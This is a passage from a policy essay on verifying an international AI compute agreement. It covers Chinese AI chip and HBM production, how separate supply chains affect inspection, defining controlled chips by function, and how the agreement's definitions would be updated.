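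Chinese developers have had mixed results with the chips. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia. Running finished models is easier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese companies have begun to serve leading open models on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and to train some models on domestic hardware. American policy gives them more reason to use domestic chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes moves in November to cut off smuggled Nvidia chips and the ones Chinese companies rent abroad.

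The memory branch is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates in which CXMT's HBM production rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even then, Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. But a million H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so an agreement with a fixed limit would have to account for them.

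### Few sites, twice over

A second chain would add fabs, memory plants and packaging plants to the list, but the total would still be manageable. The loss of independent records, such as records of Korean memory sales to packagers in Taiwan, is more serious. If SMIC makes the dies, CXMT makes the memory and another Chinese company packages them, one government could order all three to falsify their records. The United States will be in a similar position if TSMC, Micron and Intel do all the steps on American soil. In either case, inspectors would have to do more of the counting themselves.

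The most useful stage may also differ between the two supply chains. Counting HBM covers nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, while in China inspectors would do better to start from the logic dies. An agreement could use a different stage for each chain, but each government might suspect that the other had got easier terms.

Separate chains also weaken the threat of cutting off a country that breaks the rules. But they might make inspection easier to negotiate, because each side would have plants to open to inspectors and secrets to protect, as the Hexapartite countries did.

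### Keeping the rule up to date

An agreement that named HBM, CoWoS or the three-nanometre process would soon need rewriting. Negotiators could instead define the controlled item by its function, as INFCIRC/153 does with isotope separation. They might cover any packaged device above a set arithmetic speed, whatever its memory or manufacturer. This would include the 950PR, but also some consumer products, just as the American thresholds of 2023 covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. A second test, of how fast a device exchanges data with others, would exclude most gaming cards, but Nvidia got round this kind of test with the A800 and H800. It is probably safer to cover some harmless products than to allow such workarounds.

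The definition would need a yearly review to keep pace with new chips. Designers would have to register a new chip before its first production wafers are made, much as paragraph 45 requires notice of a change to a nuclear plant. Epoch AI allows about five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. Inspectors could use a similar interval to decide where to count the new product. Some events, such as the first mass production of an AI chip without HBM, should prompt an immediate review.

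Some body must also have the power to update the agreement's definitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for updating its schedules of chemicals, but its members made no changes between 1997 and 2019. They then added the Novichok nerve agents, about twenty months after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury. A compute agreement could not wait that long. If its definitions could change only by consensus, the United States or China could keep its newest chip out of the count by withholding agreement. Negotiators could avoid this by having every new chip above the minimum count until the deciding body voted to exclude it. Any delay would then burden the company seeking the exemption.
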